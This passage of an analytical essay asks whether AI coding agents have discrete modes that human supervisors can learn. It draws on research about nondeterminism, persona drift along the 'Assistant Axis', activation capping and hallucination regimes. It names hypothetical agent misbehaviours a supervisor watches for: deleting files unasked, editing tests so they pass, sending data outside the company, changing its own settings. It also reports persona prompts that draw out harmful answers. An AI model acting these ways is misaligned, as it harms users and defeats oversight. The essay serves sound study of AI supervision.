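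The trouble is that refinement deals in what can happen and ignores how likely it is. Physicists who study random processes have a version that includes probability. In *Computational Mechanics*, two histories are equivalent if and only if they give the same probabilities to every future. For two contexts $h$ and $h'$, that means

$$h \sim h' \iff P(F \mid h) = P(F \mid h') \ \text{for every future } F.$$

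As *What Is a Macrostate?* points out, this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it puts each possible past in exactly one class. The classes exclude one another, as modes should. The difficulty for agents is the number of classes.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten tokens already allow

$$(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$$

different contexts, and a coding agent's context can run to many thousands of tokens. These would not be a problem if most of them were equivalent, but there is good evidence that hardly any are. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied the internal representation from which a model computes its scores for the next token. They proved that two different prompts almost surely give two different representations in the standard kind of language model.

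Their proof treats the distance between the two representations as a function of the model's parameters. The function is smooth in a strong sense, so it is zero either for all parameters or only on a set so small that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of being in it. The researchers constructed parameters for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Developers start training from random parameters, and the proof shows that ordinary training doesn't move a model into that set. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same representation.

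*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from a model's representations to its responses. It shows that, with probability one, no two system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a context) give the same distribution of responses to every query. These results assume exact arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantisation, storing a model's numbers more coarsely to save memory, can give two prompts the same representation. Deployed models may therefore have some contexts that are exactly equivalent, but there is no reason to expect that grouping these together would leave only a short list of modes.

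Most of the differences are harmless. An extra comma slightly changes the probabilities of what follows and so, strictly speaking, creates a new state. Human-factors researchers met the same problem long before language models. Gavin Doherty, whose doctoral thesis Bredereke and Lankenau discuss, found that for virtually any two states of an interactive system, some sequence of inputs can tell them apart. He concluded that any account of modes has to begin by leaving out what doesn't matter to the user.

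### How far the reduction helps

Suppose a supervisor cares about only four things the agent might do before it next reports back: delete files without asking, edit a test so that it passes, send data outside the company, or change its own settings. If each of these is either possible or impossible, there are at most $2^4 = 16$ modes, however long the context is, which is few enough for a person to learn.

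A harness or a sandbox can make an event impossible, and for such events the reduction works as intended. Every other event has a probability between zero and one. The reduced state of the agent is then a list of four probabilities, so an agent with a 2.0% chance of deleting files is in a different state from one with a 2.1% chance. The reduction has removed the wording of the context from the description but still leaves a continuous range of states.

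Somebody also has to choose the events. Bredereke and Lankenau assume that people in the field agree on what counts as an event. They think this is true of safety-critical systems, because pilots and cockpit designers don't argue about whether a lighted sign is relevant to flying. People who use coding agents might well disagree about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it, or whether an agent should ask before it removes a temporary file it made.

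The choice of events strongly affects how variable an agent looks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, but the arguments the agents passed to their tools, such as dates and search terms, had an average similarity of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

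The sequences of tools the agents called had an average similarity of 0.87. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. A run that called "search, read, email" and a run that called "search, email" differ by one deletion, so their similarity is $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$.

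Agents got 90.2% of runs right where the order in which they used tools was stable, compared with 61.2% where it varied. Variation in the arguments they gave those tools made no clear difference. These results come from one independent researcher's small benchmark, but they are roughly what the theory would predict, because a coarser description keeps the differences that matter and drops most of the rest.

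The result is about task success, however, and a description that predicts success well may be too coarse for safety. An agent that deletes a scratch file and one that deletes the user's home directory may call the same tool with different arguments, so a supervisor who records only tool names would put them in the same mode.

### Why tolerance does not yield clean modes

One way to handle the continuous range is to treat states as the same when they are close enough. Suppose the agent has a 2%, 6% and 10% chance of deleting files without asking in three different contexts, and the supervisor doesn't care about differences of up to 5 percentage points.

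The 2% context matches the 6% context, and the 6% context matches the 10% context, because each pair differs by only 4 points. But the 2% and 10% contexts don't match, because they differ by 8 points. If matching contexts must share a mode, all three share one, even though two of them don't match. If contexts that don't match must be in different modes, we have to separate the 6% context from one of its neighbours, and we have no basis in the numbers for choosing which.

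A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because one can always find three contexts that are closer together and raise the same problem. The relation "within 5 points of" isn't transitive, whereas "exactly the same as" is. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) proves the general version for language models, showing that a similarity threshold gives only a tolerance relation on strings of text, which need not be transitive, while an equivalence between distributions divides the strings into classes.

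This matters when extracting a list of states from a neural network. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) describes a method for turning such networks into small machines with a finite number of states. The method requires a "variation tolerance", the largest difference in next-token probabilities to ignore. A simple program that compared each new context with its existing groups could find different modes in the same agent depending on the order of the contexts. It would group the 6% context with whichever of the 2% and 10% contexts it processed first.

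Fixed bands avoid the ambiguity by giving every context exactly one mode. We could put everything below 5% in one mode, everything from 5% to just under 10% in the next, and so on. But then 4.9% and 5.1% are in different modes, while 5.1% and 9.9% share one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this trade-off for programs that learn by trial and error and group situations by the estimated value of each action. With fixed bands, the best grouping can have up to $2^{|A|}$ times as many groups as the best one based on tolerance, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, because a boundary can cut each group in two along every action. If the same reasoning carries over to our four safety events, the factor could be as high as 16.

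The best case for fixed bands is that a supervisor often has a reason to put a boundary in a particular place. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to review the agent's next steps and 100 minutes to recover from an unwanted deletion. Reviewing is worthwhile if

$$p \times 100 > 5, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 5\%.$$

The supervisor should leave the 2% context alone and review the other two. This sensibly divides the contexts into two modes, but the division comes from the demands on the supervisor's time. If recovery took 1,000 minutes, the boundary would be at 0.5% and all three contexts would be in the same mode, even though the agent had not changed.

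Rolland's designers also had to choose a boundary. In Bredereke's example, every speed above 80 centimetres per second counts as "fast". But anyone can measure a wheelchair's speed, while no instrument shows the chance that an agent will delete a file. A single run from the 2%, 6% or 10% context has a 98%, 94% or 90% chance, respectively, of ending without a deletion.

### The same prompt, different behaviour

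Bredereke and Lankenau's first recommendation is to make the machine deterministic. If it can choose between several courses of action by itself, the user has to keep track of all of them, and there are soon too many to follow. If such a choice is unavoidable, the machine should signal which course it took.

Agents break the first part of this advice by design, because they draw each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, doesn't remove the randomness in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs for each combination of model, harness and temperature. Between runs with identical settings, the share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. It varied about as much at temperature zero as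 at the usual settings, because the hardware and the way servers group requests cause small rounding differences.

An average over 500 problems hides most of the variation between attempts at the same problem. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. Given five attempts at each, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Runs typically split within the first 1% of their text. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for a particular class in the code, and the other planned to check the source code. The first searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. If the two runs were in the same state at token 93, that state could lead to either success or failure,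 and a supervisor could not have predicted which from any indicator.

These were open models, none of them at the frontier, and stronger ones may be more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. It fully solved 42 in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. A supervisor could predict the outcome of nearly every task after seeing one run. Results may vary more on longer work. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional office software, found that the same model could get very different scores on the same task, most of all when the task involved several applications.

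An agent can be predictable without being good. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of four models and found averages of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model. Consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers. On the hardest questions, though, models behaved consistently in 61 cases and were consistently wrong in 52 of them. This is less of a problem for mode confusion than it sounds, because a user who knows that an agent always fails at a certain task will not be surprised when it does.

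Even full determinism would not be enough to make an agent predictable. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly gave two small models the same prompts at temperature zero. For one of them, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs. The figure rose to 57% when the prompts varied by synonyms or small rewordings. The study compared only the wording of answers, so much of this variation may be harmless paraphrase. Still, if a deterministic agent's behaviour depended on such details, only an engineer who had the exact context could reproduce it, and nobody else could predict it.

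The advice to signal each choice is easier to follow. When a harness shows the command that the model has requested and waits for approval, the user can see which choice was sampled before the command runs. This shows only one choice, and the agent makes another at the next step.

### Expecting anything

Refinement has a loophole: a user who expects that anything might happen can never suffer from mode confusion, because every machine refines that user's mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this. They distinguish a user who is wrong from one who knows that they don't know, and they treat the second user's difficulty as one of mental effort. That is reasonable if the user doesn't know which of two tones a phone will give. The loophole matters more for agents than for wheelchairs, because "it could do anything" is close to literally true of an agent, and knowing this doesn't help the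 user decide whether to leave it unattended.

So the definition needs expectations expressed as calibrated probabilities. A supervisor is well calibrated if, for example, agents delete files in about 2% of the cases where the supervisor estimates a 2% chance. We could then say that mode confusion occurs when the supervisor's estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the supervisor should act. With the 5% threshold from above, a supervisor who believes the chance is 2% when it is 10% is confused, and leaves the agent alone when they shouldn't. A supervisor who believes it is 6% is also mistaken, but will review the agent's steps anyway.

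This repairs the definition, but calibration takes practice on repeated cases, and an agent's exact context rarely repeats in ordinary use. Supervisors can therefore learn only how often agents delete files in a given kind of context. They must first group contexts to form the expectations that the definition requires, and the tolerance example shows that the agent's behaviour doesn't determine a unique grouping. Measured profiles of behaviour could replace such groups.

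### Confusion without a list of modes

This view lets us talk about mode confusion even when no designer has built any modes. Rolland's software was a loop that read the sensors, chose a routine, and set the motors. The user's picture of it instead had four parts: halted, under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle, and steering back to the original course. Bredereke and Lankenau could still compare the software with the user's picture, because refinement depends only on which events each allows or refuses.

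The comparison found mistakes. The user in the study was Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair extensively and had seen its source code. He wrongly believed that the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the wheelchair stopped. In a tight space, the steering position could determine whether the wheelchair got past an obstacle.

The two researchers also sort mode confusions by cause, and these causes apply fairly well to agents. A user can misunderstand the machine, as Lankenau did. A user can ignore something that matters, as when a supervisor watches for deleted files but not for edited tests. A user can miss an event, as when Rolland braked for an obstacle behind the driver's head, which it sometimes did, or when a supervisor overlooks one command among hundreds in an agent's log. A user can also lose track, as Degani did after ten miles. All of these can happen to someone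 supervising an agent that has no modes in the designers' sense.

On this view, the list of modes is no longer short. Even after the reduction to three speeds and a few kinds of obstacle, the software that compared Rolland with Lankenau's mental model had to work through about 100,000 states. A computer can handle that many, but Lankenau used only four when driving. Those four had names, and someone could have taught them to a new user in an afternoon or shown them on a row of lamps. The remedy for the unseen obstacles was in fact a light that came on when the software was avoiding something or steering back. An agent's distinguishable behaviours have no such names, and learning that the agent had just entered one of $10^{50}$ states would not help a supervisor prepare for its next action.

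## The view that an agent's behaviour varies by degree

An agent's character may vary along a few continuous dimensions. If so, a supervisor could describe the agent by its position on each one instead of naming a mode, just as a driver describes a car's speed with a number instead of a name.

The best evidence for this view comes from models' internals. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a dimension inside three open models that tracks how far a model is from its usual manner as a helpful assistant. The study covered chat, so applying its results to agents requires an inference.

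### Characters as points in a space

A language model uses a series of layers to compute its scores for the next token. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A persona is the character that a model's output expresses. Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, including "consultant", "gamer", "ghost" and "hive". They wrote five prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged how far each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that failed to play the role. They averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get one point for each role, or two if the model played it fully in some answers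 and partly in others. They located the default assistant by asking the same questions without assigning a role.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. If we plot people's height against their arm span, the points lie close to a sloping line, because tall people usually have long arms. The first principal component runs along that line, and the second runs at right angles to it and captures the remaining variation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

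Four components explained 70% of the variance between roles in Google's Gemma 2 27B. It took eight components in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These components describe differences between characters, and they explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat answers. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

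Even a few dimensions are hard to turn into a list of modes. If we divided each component into low, medium and high, Gemma's four components would give $3^4 = 81$ combinations, Qwen's eight would give $3^8 = 6{,}561$, and Llama's 19 would give $3^{19}$, or about 1.2 billion. Tracking 19 values is a lot of work, but it is easier than naming every combination as a separate mode.

### The Assistant Axis

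The first component was very similar in all three models. It ranged from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end of this component, but somewhere in the middle of the others.

Lu and colleagues used this to define the Assistant Axis, which is the average of the activations for the default assistant minus the average for the roles that the model played fully:

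$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto $v$, which measures how far they extend in that direction. A higher value means the model is closer to its default persona.

To find out whether this position affects behaviour, the researchers steered each model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it wrote. They chose 50 roles that a model would normally play while still calling itself an AI, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" In one example, they prompted Qwen to act as a debugger. Without steering, it gave its name as Qwen. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and wrote of praying to "the god of the code".

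In all three models, stronger steering away from the assistant's perspective increased the share of answers written from another perspective. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

Steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Prompts telling a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with such requests produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still engaged with the question, but harmlessly.

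### Drift during a conversation

A model can also move along the axis without anyone steering it. Persona drift is movement away from the default assistant persona during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. They repeated this with three different models as the user.

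In coding and writing, the average position moved a little but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy and philosophy, it moved a long way towards the other end. This happened in all three target models, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fitted a regression to predict a model's position from the latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next answer, but only 10% of the variance in the change from its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved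 it away.

Lu and colleagues may be right that the model's position responds afresh to each message rather than persisting from earlier in the conversation, but the regression doesn't establish this. A model with a persistent state could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model settled into one position at the start of every coding conversation and a different one at the start of every therapy conversation, and stayed there whatever the user wrote. A message about a failing test would still predict the position well, because it would indicate what kind of conversation it came from. It would not predict changes in position, because there would be none. Lu and colleagues do note that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far.

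A single conversation with Qwen is better evidence for the effect of recent messages. Qwen's position dropped when the user's first message told it to act as a broker of inside information. It also fell when the user asked for a fictional backstory, and rose when the user asked for explanations. After enough ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused one in half of the repeated runs.

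When the researchers built the axis, they had the default assistant and the roles answer the same questions. This makes it less likely that the axis only measures topic, even though therapy and coding conversations are about different things. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied a related set of persona directions and found that about 90% of it lay outside the topic directions and about 82% outside the style directions.

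### Position and harm

Drift matters more to a supervisor if it affects harmful behaviour as well as tone. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues gave models roles that put them at many different positions in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between position in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate.

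Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, position alone predicted harmful answers poorly. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A supervisor would need to know which way a model had drifted, as well as how far.

The researchers also tried to prevent drift by stopping the position from falling below a set value, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations $h$ as follows:

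$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis, with $v$ scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is $-2$, so the formula adds $2v$ to $h$, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and $h$ stays the same.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. In one conversation, uncapped Llama ended up endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

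The cap comes from a trade-off between safety and ability, although it looks like a boundary between two modes. Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the positions in their data, and chose the 25th because it gave the best balance. A developer who cared less about ability could have picked a higher value for the same model.

### Averages can hide jumps

Lu and colleagues themselves refer to a model's "default Assistant mode" and say that familiar questions keep the model in it. This may only be a convenient phrase, but their data are compatible with a literal reading.

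Their drift curves are averages over up to 100 conversations, and an average can fall smoothly even if no single conversation does. Imagine 15 conversations of 15 turns each. Every conversation starts at position 1 and drops abruptly to 0, each at a different turn. After $t$ turns, the average position is

$$1 - \frac{t}{15}.$$

This is a straight line. After five turns the average is 0.67, though every conversation is at either 1 or 0.

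The steering curves have the same weakness. They show a gradual increase in the share of answers written as somebody else, but each of Qwen's answers as a debugger gave one name, such as Alex Carter, and none blended two identities.

Plots of single conversations are more informative. In the conversation with the distressed user, Llama's position declined slowly over many turns, as the gradual view predicts. However, these are a few case studies the researchers selected, and each point averages all the tokens in one answer.

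A continuous space can also have regions where a model tends to stay, just as a landscape can have valleys although its height varies continuously. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reinterpret the plot of a conversation in which Qwen moved towards claims of consciousness. They think a persona is best understood as a region of the space, because the activations fluctuate within a range. If models tend to enter certain regions and stay there, the space has natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for such regions partial, and strongest for the assistant's region.

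The single straight axis is also a simplification, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. *PersonaManifold* (2026) examined three smaller models and found that personas lay on a curved surface of about 15 to 23 dimensions, with professional roles such as teachers and doctors in dense clusters. So some of the billion combinations for Llama may not match any persona. But the researchers asked for these roles, so the clusters don't show that a model stops at them when it drifts.

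The axis also differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Chinese axis had an average similarity of 0.51 to the axes for other languages, which had an average similarity of 0.79 to one another. Measuring a Chinese conversation's position along the English axis could therefore be misleading.

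### A continuous variable can drive a discrete act

Even if a model's internal state varies smoothly, its actions may not. An agent either deletes a file or doesn't. The formula that turns scores into probabilities shows how a small internal change can produce a large change in behaviour. If a model has only two options and the score for calling a tool exceeds the score for answering directly by $d$, then at a temperature of 1 the probability of a call is

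$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

| Score difference $d$ | Probability of a call |
|---|---|
| −9.2 | 0.01% |
| −4.6 | 1% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 4.6 | 99% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% |

Each row raises $d$ by the same amount, but nearly all of the change in probability happens in the middle rows. If $d$ is usually far from zero, someone watching the agent will see what looks like a switch.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a variable of this kind in five open models. For each model, they averaged the activations for the questions it was most likely to start answering with a tool call, and subtracted the average for the questions where this was least likely. Adding a multiple of the resulting direction to the model's activations changed how often it called tools. At a strength of −2, none of the five models called tools, while at +2,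 four called them on every question and the fifth on 82%. In the smallest model, going from −4 to +4 changed the logarithm of the call's probability by 37, about four times the change in $d$ needed to go from 1% to 99% in the table.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the text surrounding a request in an agent's prompt makes a tool call likely by default, and that the meaning of the request can suppress that tendency. It also found a direction in the model's activations that underlies the decision.

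An agent with a continuous internal variable can still have modes, just as a car's cruise control is either engaged or not while the car's speed varies continuously. But sharp changes in behaviour don't prove that an agent has modes. A tool call ends when the tool returns its result, and neither study of tool calls shows that an agent stores anything like the cruise control's record that it was engaged.

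### Evidence from agents

Lu and colleagues tested non-frontier models from 2024 and 2025 in chats without tools, with thinking switched off. The models drifted little in coding conversations, which would be reassuring for coding agents if it held over thousands of steps.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested longer work using 57 real sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They discarded each copy after the answer, so the questions could not affect the session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the score after the real session.

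In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had an average gap of at least 0.30. In tests of newer models across several sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. For four older Claude models, the researchers also measured when the gap appeared.

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
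| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

The change in Sonnet 4.6 between steps 5 and 25 looks like a jump but could equally be a steep slope, because there are no measurements in between and each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. This is evidence against drift building up slowly over a session, but not against differences of degree, since the size of the gap varied between sessions.

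The size of the gap, and even its direction, also depended on which model judged the sessions. Five judge models gave average gaps from −0.12 to 0.17 for the same set of sessions. Their results were more consistent on which models drifted most.

Ding and colleagues also tested the Assistant Axis itself, using Qwen 3 32B. After a long session had moved the model away from the assistant end, they steered it back. Its position on the axis recovered, but the judge's score did not, and tended to fall as the steering got stronger. The recovery in position means little by itself, because steering along an axis necessarily moves activations along it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis, had to correct for this effect. A different intervention might have worked, since Ding and colleagues steered at only one layer, while Lu and colleagues had to cap activations at several layers at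 once to get useful results. Nobody has yet shown that the axis controls how a coding agent presents itself after a long session.

A supervisor also needs to know how an agent works more than how it presents itself, since an agent that claims to love Python may still check its edits carefully. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports on traits closer to the work and finds no common pattern. As steering got stronger, its effects on autonomy and deference grew smoothly until the model's output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths and then settled into a new, stable behaviour, unlike the steady increase that Chen and colleagues found. Steering for persistence and for attitude to risk only made the agent ask the user less often, and no other action took the place of asking.

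## The view that agents fall into regimes nobody designed

In those steering experiments, eagerness to use tools settled into a new, stable behaviour, as one would expect if agents fall into regimes. On this view, an agent that cuts corners differs in kind from one that works carefully, and once it starts cutting corners it tends to continue, although nobody designed it to have two ways of working.

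### What would count as evidence

One sign of distinct regimes would be two clusters of outcomes with little between them, provided the measure is fine enough to pick up anything in between. Exam results form two clusters if the examiners record only "pass" and "fail", however the marks are spread.

Another sign of regimes would be a sharp change in behavior after a small change, such as one more message or a slightly larger task. This is weak evidence by itself, because the smooth variable behind a tool call can also produce one.

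Stronger evidence would be an agent whose behaviour did not change back when its circumstances did. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 18 degrees and off when it rises above 22. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. If an agent's behaviour depended only on its current circumstances, restoring the circumstances would restore the behaviour. An agent with hysteresis might start cutting corners because of a tight deadline and continue after the user lifted it.

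### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) makes the most direct claim to have found such regimes. It studies hallucination, where a model produces plausible but false text. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. A program searched each completion for key words and labelled it correct, hallucinated or neither. Akarlar called 27 of the prompts "bifurcating" because each produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated answers.

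| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Bifurcating |
|---|---|---|
| False premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe") | 14 | 12 |
| Invented people, places and theories | 22 | 8 |
| Plain facts | 14 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Common misconceptions | 3 | 1 |
| Chained reasoning | 4 | 0 |

These counts come from the full list of results. Akarlar's own summary has 13 bifurcating false-premise prompts, which would make the total 28.

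One prompt asked for the capital of Myanmar. The model gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, in three runs and a wrong answer, such as Yangon, in the other 17. Before the first token, the next-token probabilities are identical in every run because the prompt is the same. Akarlar compared the average probabilities in correct runs with those in hallucinated runs. For 23 of the 25 prompts in this analysis, the averages were far apart after one token. The other two prompts, both arithmetic, took two tokens, and no prompt showed a gradual drift.

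Akarlar concludes that the model settles early into one of two "basins", regions of its internal states that draw in nearby states and hold them. But once one run has written "Yangon" and another "Naypyidaw", the model has a different input in each, so its next probabilities would differ even without basins. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the fork and not its mechanism. Sorting the runs by outcome before comparing them also makes the two groups more likely to look different.

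The two clusters of answers aren't strong evidence either. There is no intermediate answer between Yangon and Naypyidaw, so questions like this one would produce separate answers whatever happened inside the model.

### Easier to corrupt than to repair

Akarlar's main evidence comes from activation patching, which means taking a run heading for one outcome, replacing its activations at one layer with those from a run that had the other outcome, and letting the model continue. Akarlar tried this at each of the model's 28 layers, with three trials on each of eight bifurcating prompts, for a total of 24 trials per layer.

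Patching activations from a hallucinated run into a correct run corrupted it in up to 87.5% of trials (21 of 24). Patching in the other direction repaired the hallucinated run in at most 33.3% (8 of 24). Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for repair. Patching four consecutive tokens at one layer raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. If a model falls into error easily but needs sustained intervention to get out, that resistance to reversal would indicate a regime.

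The highest figures are less reliable than the averages. With 24 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the best repair rate runs from 18% to 53%, and choosing the best of 28 layers tends to select one whose rate was high partly by chance. The corruption rate of 87.5% came from layer 20, but two other experiments with the same patch there gave rates between 58% and 67%.

The lack of a control for corruption matters more. For the repairs, Akarlar ran the prompts again without any patch to show that the results were not just luck, and 10.4% of the answers were correct. If only about one answer in ten is correct anyway, a patch that merely disturbs a run could turn many correct runs wrong and few wrong runs correct. The asymmetry would then reflect which answer was more common, not which basin was deeper. Akarlar could test this by patching correct runs with activations from other correct runs.

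A further experiment looked for regimes before the model had written anything. A simple linear predictor used the activations at the end of the prompt to estimate how often the model would hallucinate in response, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the true rate. The activations also formed five groups, but these largely matched the kinds of prompt in the table, and the predictor did not work reliably within any one kind. The groups also overlapped, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means tight, well-separated ones. Akarlar says that "regime" here describes patterns of risk and does not imply fully discrete internal states.

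Akarlar writes that bifurcation "lies on a continuum". Six prompts narrowly missed the definition because they produced only one correct answer or only one hallucinated answer. The study tested one small model completing sentences, with no tools and no task to carry out.

### A sharp boundary in interactive agents

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested agents on tasks with many steps to see whether their ability to keep track of their surroundings declines smoothly or breaks down suddenly as the tasks get harder.

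The researchers' main environment is a simulated puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. They varied the number of things to keep track of, which they call state size, and the number of conditions that link each subgoal to the current situation, which they call state dependency. They tested state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and state dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and ran the agent 100 times on each of the 16 combinations, for up to 40 steps per run. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero.

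At size 5 the agent always succeeded. At size 10 its success rate fell as dependency increased, and at sizes 20 and 40 it always failed. A drop between neighbouring settings counted as a cliff only if a strict statistical test showed that it exceeded 30 percentage points, and the main results passed. A finer scan at the lowest dependency put the boundary at a size of about 14.

The same scan put the boundary at 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. These numbers don't support Song and Cai's claim that stronger models reach the boundary later, because GPT-4o mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, reached it later than GPT-4o did. None of these models is near the frontier of late 2026, so we can infer little about current agents from these sizes.

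The choice of puzzle favoured a sharp result. Song and Cai chose it after a pilot in which only this puzzle met their criteria, one of which was a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels. They also found a similar pattern in two other environments, one involving navigation and the other chains of tool calls. In the navigation task, success depended on both variables, so the boundary ran diagonally across the grid.

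Performance can drop sharply even when failures come from small errors adding up, although Song and Cai argue that the decline would be relatively gradual. If a task takes 40 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right with probability $q$, the chance of success is $q^{40}$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 90% | 1% |

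When accuracy at each step falls from 99% to 95%, the success rate falls by 54 points. This overstates the effect because real agents can recover from some mistakes, but it shows that success can drop steeply without a steep drop in how well the agent performs at any single step.

More useful evidence comes from comparing the agent's picture of the world, which it wrote down in a fixed format at every step, with the simulator's record. In all three environments, the picture became unreliable before the agent's first invalid action in 71% to 78% of failed runs near the boundary, typically by two steps. In the puzzle, Haiku's picture was on average 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps. The decline looks gradual, but these averages could hide jumps in individual runs, as Lu and colleagues' drift curves could.

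The boundary at size 14 separates easy tasks from hard ones, so it is more like a capacity limit than a mode. An agent that acts on a false picture of the world is a better candidate for a regime, since it chooses reasonable actions for a situation that no longer exists. But Song and Cai do not establish whether the agent stays in that condition. They did not shrink a task halfway through to see if the agent recovered, and they leave the distinction between recoverable and persistent errors to future work.

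### Regimes created by training

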